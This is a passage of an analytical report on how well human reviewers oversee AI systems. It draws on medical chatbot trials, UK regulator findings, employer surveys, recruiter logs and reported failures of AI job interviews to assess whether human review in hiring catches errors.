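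Other people checked the supervisors' work. After the first ten patients, the clinic paused recruitment while staff read the transcripts and other data to see whether the supervision was working. They made no changes. Later, three physicians rated each conversation, none of whom had supervised it. They gave few unfavourable ratings, mostly for gaps in the patient's medical or family history. These ratings make it less likely that the supervisors overlooked serious problems, although rating a conversation's quality isn't quite the same as judging whether someone should have stopped it.

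The second human check was less reliable. The doctor who saw the patient was supposed to get the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to review either. Doctors therefore confirmed a review for only 44 of the 98 appointments, or 45%. The true figure is probably higher, because many doctors didn't return the survey. Brodeur and colleagues explain that staff had to store the transcripts securely and email them, which took time.

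An employer could have the software block a decision until the recruiter opens the interview record, though this wouldn't ensure that the recruiter reads it.

Assigning a physician to watch every chat also saves no physician time. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, was closer to the monitoring that a large employer might want, because staff oversaw many conversations over several weeks. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell more among those who used the chatbot.

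Brodeur and colleagues report that staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted participants if a response was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in danger. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as when a participant expressed suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses 13 times, such as when Therabot gave medical advice.

Only the 13 corrections were for mistakes by the AI. In the other 15 cases, Therabot may have responded well to someone who still needed a person's help. An employer should also count these two kinds of cases separately, because an applicant who becomes ill during an interview may need a recruiter even if the AI has done nothing wrong.

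Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages each. If about half of the 210 participants had access to it, they sent about 27,000 messages in total, and the 13 corrections by staff amount to roughly one per 2,000 replies. This could mean that Therabot rarely made mistakes, or that staff missed many of them while reading thousands of harmless replies. The published summary gives no independent count of inappropriate replies, so we can't calculate what share of them staff caught.

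The timing of conversations makes monitoring harder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of Therabot rose at times such as the middle of the night. Clinicians could take over a conversation within minutes, according to Vedadi and colleagues, but participants could still read a bad reply before anyone corrected it. Heinz told DHInsights, a health technology publication, that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

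Vedadi and colleagues also describe a stricter system at the French health company Alan. A doctor must rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. The doctor later reviews the whole conversation and writes a summary for the patient. A 15-minute limit works for a text chat that someone can return to later in the day. PSG's typical AI interview lasted less than 10 minutes, so under the same limit it could have ended before anyone rated the first question.

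Some teams use software alerts to reduce how much staff have to read. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required contacting the participant. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor a chatbot for students and receive alerts about harmful content, but the system never raised one.

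These results show that staff can respond quickly to a small number of alerts. They provide little evidence about dangerous messages that the software fails to flag. The teams could look for such messages in a random sample of the conversations without alerts.

### Differences between these trials and job interviews

Employers have more time than clinics to review a conversation afterward, since most applicants can wait a day or two for a decision and a patient with chest pain can't. A recruiter could therefore use something like the clinician cockpit, with the recording and transcript beside the AI's assessment. She would also need an easy way to call the applicant with a question, just as the physicians could ask for a follow-up consultation.

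Approving each message is much harder in a voice interview. The tutors supervising LearnLM had time to read each draft because students expect short pauses in a text chat. In a phone interview, a reviewer would have almost no time to read a question before the AI had to ask it. Employers could use this kind of approval for text interviews. They could also have a recruiter ask the AI's questions herself, but that would take as much of her time as an ordinary interview.

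Reviewers in these trials also had far fewer cases than PSG's core recruiters, who each handled about 1,400 applications in three months. The 20 physicians in the g-AMIE trial reviewed 180 cases in total, or about nine each. The seven AMIE supervisors watched about 14 chats each, and each LearnLM tutor checked about 213 short messages over seven weeks. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the boredom and fatigue that a recruiter might experience after hundreds of similar interviews.

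The supervisors also had fewer reasons to approve bad work than recruiters do. The AMIE supervisors' job was to keep patients safe, and Vedadi and colleagues told their reviewers to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A recruiter often has to fill vacancies quickly and rarely learns which rejected applicants were good. Even the physicians, with better incentives and only a few cases each, didn't reliably improve g-AMIE's diagnoses, so an employer shouldn't assume that busy recruiters will improve an AI's scores.

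Patients also got another chance to correct mistakes. Nearly everyone who chatted with AMIE later saw a doctor, whereas an applicant rejected after an AI interview usually has no further conversation with the employer. An AI interviewer could at least read back a summary, as AMIE does. If the summary states that the applicant handled fifty calls an hour, she can correct it to fifteen before a recruiter sees the record. The AMIE studies don't report how many errors patients corrected this way, and an applicant can't correct a low score she doesn't see.

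An employer could test its own reviewers with before-and-after ratings like those in the g-AMIE trial. It could take 100 AI assessments, keep a copy of each from before the recruiter's changes, and ask outside recruiters to rate both versions without telling them which was which. The raters would need the recordings to judge whether either version was right. They would probably also disagree about some applicants, since three raters in Vedadi and colleagues' preparatory work agreed only 80% of the time on whether a message contained individual medical advice. The employer could start with facts that the raters can check in the recording, such as whether the applicant said "fifteen" or "fifty".

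## Employer records, audits and reported failures

Supervisors in those medical and teaching trials knew researchers would study their work. Recruiters usually work without that scrutiny, and few employers publish what their reviewers do. The evidence on ordinary practice comes from a regulator's talks with employers, surveys of managers, recruiting and personnel records, and complaints by applicants who noticed something was wrong.

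### What UK employers believed about their reviewers

*Recruitment rewired*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers mostly used software early in the hiring process, to score CVs, written applications, games and psychometric tests. Some tools also scored transcripts of in-person or video interviews, or predicted applicants' personalities from the language and tone of their speech, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. The ICO doesn't describe an AI interviewer that chose its own follow-up questions, so its findings are more about how applicants were evaluated than how interviews were conducted.

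Most of the employers thought their software only supported decisions made by people. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. The ICO concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, which require the legal safeguards described earlier.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers. In its case study, a manager can see each applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

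This manager has the authority and information that the designs discussed earlier require, but she reviews only candidates the software already rates highly, so she will rarely catch a wrongful rejection.

Her behaviour is easy to understand. In another of the ICO's examples, a company gets about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. If all the applicants were eligible, spending two minutes on each of the 9,900 rejections would take 330 hours. The company bought the software to avoid that work. The ICO acknowledges the conflict but insists that employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

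The ICO doesn't count an employer's specialists helping to configure the scores as involvement in a decision, because they finish before anyone applies. A review can also come too late. *Algorithms in the hiring room* (James and Capper, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the findings, gives the example of applicants who go through a video stage after an earlier test has already fixed the outcome, so a recruiter's review of the videos can't change it.

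Many employers had not fully assessed whether their hiring process was fair, and only a few regularly reviewed the outcomes for bias. If a tool gave one group slightly lower scores, most of these employers would probably not have noticed. Many did, however, have a standard procedure for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis for adding the missing safeguards.

The ICO says that its work was "not an audit or investigation". Employers chose to take part, so they may have been more careful or more confident than average. The ICO names no employer and uses words such as "most" and "frequently" where counts would be more useful. It looked at processes rather than what happened to applicants, so it can't say how many people the software wrongly rejected. An employer could learn more from its own logs by counting, for each colour, how often managers opened applicants'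 answers before rejecting them.

In 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. According to Zhao and Wei, the ICO found tools that filtered people by protected characteristics or inferred their ethnicity or gender, and some that kept personal data indefinitely. A hiring manager who sees only a score could hardly discover these problems, even by reviewing each applicant carefully.

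The ICO gives two slightly different accounts of what it did next. Its news release, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), says that it wrote to 16 organisations and that they committed to act on its recommendations. Its *Next steps* page says that it wrote to the employers that were probably making automated decisions and that 16 had "already" confirmed they would act, so it may have sent more than 16 letters. The letters set a date for improvements, but neither page mentions reopening any past rejections.

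### The claim that 80% of organisations review every rejection

Survey results seem more reassuring. When the University of Washington announced the experiment on racially biased recommendations, lead author Kyra Wilson said 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools in one survey reported they don't reject applicants without human review. She called this the dominant model. The trade publication HRD repeated the figure in *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

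In their paper, Wilson and colleagues state that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, citing a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a company that offers résumé templates and career advice. The 80% figure is almost certainly the remaining 79%, rounded up.

Resume Builder drew the opposite conclusion from its own October 2024 survey of 948 business leaders. *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process* lists as a key finding that most companies let AI reject candidates without human oversight. Resume Builder also made this the headline of its 2024 press release, *Majority of companies are having AI reject candidates without human oversight*.

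Both readings come from the same question. The table's first row shows the full split reported in Sibayan's *Majority of Firms to Adopt AI in Their Hiring Processes in 2025* (2024). The second row shows a later survey, described in HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*.

| Survey | AI may reject at any stage | AI may reject at résumé screening only | A person oversees every rejection |
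|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder, 2024 | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| Later survey | 35% | 39% | 26% |

The 80% claim combines the second and third groups, but companies in the second group let AI reject people without review at the stage where they usually have the most applicants. Only 29% of companies kept a person involved in every rejection, so SHRM's *AI Hiring Why Transparency Matters More Than Ever* reports from the same survey that 71% let AI reject candidates without human oversight.

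For AI interviews, however, the 80% claim is more accurate. Companies in the second group say a person is involved in rejections after the résumé stage, which would normally include rejections after an interview. So about 79% claimed to review rejections at the interview stage in 2024, compared with 65% in the later survey. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies, so the drop isn't good evidence of a trend.

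These figures describe what business leaders say their companies do. The employers who talked to the ICO would mostly have said that a person made the decision, and the manager who glances at red applicants would count as human oversight in such a survey. Respondents may also be describing a policy without knowing whether recruiters follow it. An admission that software rejects people on its own is somewhat more believable, since a company gains little by inventing it. The ICO cites a UK survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

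The later survey also illustrates how little a company may hear about its mistakes. Half of the companies let AI conduct interviews directly, and only 4% said candidates had given negative feedback about it. Yet 57% of those using AI in hiring worried that it could screen out qualified people. Applicants have good reason not to complain while they hope to be hired, and may see no point in it once they have been rejected.

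### What recruiters did with an AI's list

Logs avoid this problem because they record what reviewers did. Kaya and Bogers analysed records from the Danish job portal Jobindex, covering 1.35 million contacts with candidates found in a CV database. No interviews were involved. Recruiters contacted women and men at more similar rates when they used the software's recommendations than when they relied only on their own searches, though the two groups of jobs differed from the start.

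The logs also record separately which CVs recruiters saw and which candidates they contacted, so the recruiters' choices can be separated from what the system showed them. The ratios below divide the share of available women by the share of available men, so 1 means parity. The last column is an approximation calculated from the published averages.

| How the recruiter found the candidate | Ratio among CVs seen | Ratio among people contacted | A woman's chance of being contacted once seen, relative to a man's |
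|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, without using the AI's list | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| From the AI's list | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| Searching, after using the list | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

Once a CV was on the screen, recruiters were roughly a fifth more likely to contact a woman than a man, with or without the AI. This only partly made up for fewer of the available women's CVs reaching their screens. The first and last rows differ mainly in which CVs recruiters saw.

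It isn't obvious why recruiters leaned towards women, since the system hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, and could have guessed some candidates' gender from their work history. Or they may have valued qualifications that the software underrated. The software learned from candidates' responses to earlier contacts, and Kaya and Bogers suspect it picked up a bias from the time when recruiters could still see names and photos.

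A ratio below 1 isn't proof of discrimination, because it compares the people contacted with everyone who had a CV online, qualified or not. If Jobindex handled many vacancies for electricians, unbiased recruiters would contact more men. Comparing people within the same occupational category partly corrects for this. Women were over-represented among those contacted in only 13 of 87 categories. In childcare, where women had about 64% of the CVs, recruiters still contacted a larger share of the men than of the women.

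The gap narrowed during the 27 months for jobs where recruiters used the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the software's strengths and weaknesses. But the recommendations also became more balanced even though nobody had retrained the software, so some of the change probably came from a shift in who had a CV online.

Even these detailed logs don't show whether the recruiters chose well. About 15% of the people contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest didn't answer. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

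A roughly equal overall result can also hide unequal treatment. Zhao and Wei describe a 2026 audit by Galdón-Clavell of about 497,000 records from a public employment service, which matched people to vacancies in seven human and automated stages. The totals looked fair, but the audit found disparities by age, salary and particular combinations of characteristics. The auditors lacked data on qualifications and on employers' later decisions, so they couldn't tell which disparities came from the software and which from the staff.

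### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, had better information about how hires turned out. It used personnel records from 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test covered skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. It rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

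The test itself seemed to help, as new employees stayed about 15% longer after firms introduced it. Longer stays matter a great deal in jobs where many people leave within months and the employer has to train replacements.

The researchers then looked at managers who made exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. A manager might do this because she met the applicant and noticed something that a questionnaire can't measure. If managers mostly made exceptions for good reasons like this, those who made more of them should have hired better employees, or at least no worse ones.

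Their hires left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Green applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired before them. Where the researchers had data on output, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

This makes it hard to judge oversight by how often people disagree with the machine. As in the earlier examples, a manager who overrides it more often can correct more of its errors and still end up with more wrong decisions, because she also reverses more correct recommendations.

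A regulator who suspects rubber-stamping will want to see some overrides, and an employer that has none should worry. But encouraging managers to disagree more often could make hiring worse. The employer needs to know whether the overrides were right, and the managers in this study couldn't easily find out, because they couldn't see how long a rejected green applicant would have stayed.

The comparison has limits. Managers decided for themselves when to make exceptions, and length of stay is only one measure of a good employee. The test was also much simpler than an AI interview. A recruiter has clear evidence for changing a score if the recording shows that the software misheard "fifteen" as "fifty". The managers' exceptions were more like a recruiter's feeling that a candidate deserves better than her score, and *Discretion in Hiring* gives reason to distrust that kind of override.

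### Failures and complaints involving AI interviews

The technical failures in the large Philippine experiment are known because researchers counted them. Other failures become public only if someone notices them and has a reason to speak up, so the known cases show who caught the problem but not how common failures are.

In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an AI interviewer had malfunctioned during an interview for a job at a US fitness studio, repeating the phrase "vertical bar pilates" over and over. The applicant noticed at once, recorded the malfunction and posted the video on TikTok, where it spread widely.

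The video can't show whether a recruiter listened to the interview afterwards, or what would have happened to the application if the applicant had said nothing. A reviewer with the recording would have recognised the problem in a few seconds, but one who got only a low score and a note that the applicant had given no complete answers could easily have blamed her. Software could also detect that the interviewer was repeating itself and stop the call, without human judgment.

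In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* tested two AI hiring products with an invented job. Reporter Hilke Schellmann answered their English-language questions by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. Curious Thing, which interviewed people by phone, scored her English six out of nine. MyInterview, which scored recorded video answers, rated her a 73% match for the job and transcribed her German as meaningless English. A MyInterview representative said the software had inferred her personality from her intonation, not her words.

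This was effectively a planted error. Anyone who opened the transcript, even without knowing German, would have seen that the score made no sense, but a manager who sorted applicants by score would have seen a fairly good candidate. The test involved no real employer, so it doesn't show whether recruiters would have opened the transcript. Both products also predate today's language models, and their current versions may not make the same mistake.

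A complaint from March 2025 is much more contested. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and other groups filed it with the state's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law. It concerns a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she had to do a video interview on HireVue's platform, and Intuit refused her request for captions written by a person. She didn't get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening".

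The complaint alleges that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and that the process discriminated against her because of her disability and race. Both companies rejected the claims. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said the complaint was wrong about the technology and that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, no AI scored her, and the case is about captions and human judgment. The filing of the complaint does not establish either side's account.

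According to the applicant, she asked for captions before the interview, which gave a person the chance to prevent the problem. A later reviewer would have struggled to fix it, because even a perfect recording can't show how someone would have answered a question if she had been able to follow it properly. An employer that relies on review after the call still needs someone to handle such requests beforehand, with the power to offer another kind of interview.

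Official action has sometimes changed the result, though the clearest example involves written applications. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the US to teach English online. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had become suspicious, applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and got an interview. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants. They received the money about three years after applying, and the settlement was not a court finding that the allegations were true.

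That applicant's method of changing one date on a form and keeping everything else the same would be hard to use against an AI interviewer. Nobody can give the same live interview twice with only their accent changed, and the software might ask different questions the second time. To prove that an AI interviewer treated them unfairly, people will usually need the employer's recordings and scores from their own interviews and those of other applicants.

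In all four cases, an applicant or a journalist made the problem public, rather than an employer's reviewer. Reviewers may still catch errors that the public never hears about. When a recruiter spots a garbled transcript and calls the applicant back, there is no complaint and usually no news story. Employers could show how often this happens by publishing how many errors their reviewers find.

### How rejected applicants react to human involvement

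Employers might also add human review because applicants like it. Most Americans oppose letting AI make final hiring decisions, according to a 2023 Pew survey cited by Wang and colleagues. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that people react more negatively when algorithms make decisions about staff or applicants. They see the process as less fair, trust it less and find the employer less attractive. How negatively they react depends partly on how much the algorithm decides, so involving a person might soften the reaction.

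The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people completed a mock online job application and were then accepted or rejected. The researchers told them that the decision came from an algorithm, a hiring manager, or a hiring manager using an algorithm. Participants rated the decision about equally fair in each case.

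Rejection by a person can even feel worse than rejection by an algorithm. A study summarised in Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) compared people's reactions after a human or an algorithm had turned down their online application. Their immediate emotions did not differ significantly. But those rejected by a human brooded more and blamed themselves more, by about half a standard deviation, possibly because people rejected by software can tell themselves that it didn't understand them.

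These reactions don't show whether the decision was right, because applicants can't see the other candidates and often can't see their own transcript or score. An employer could put a recruiter's name on every rejection letter and have her approve the letters in batches without opening a recording. Applicants might then report that the process felt more personal, even though the number of wrongful rejections had stayed the same.
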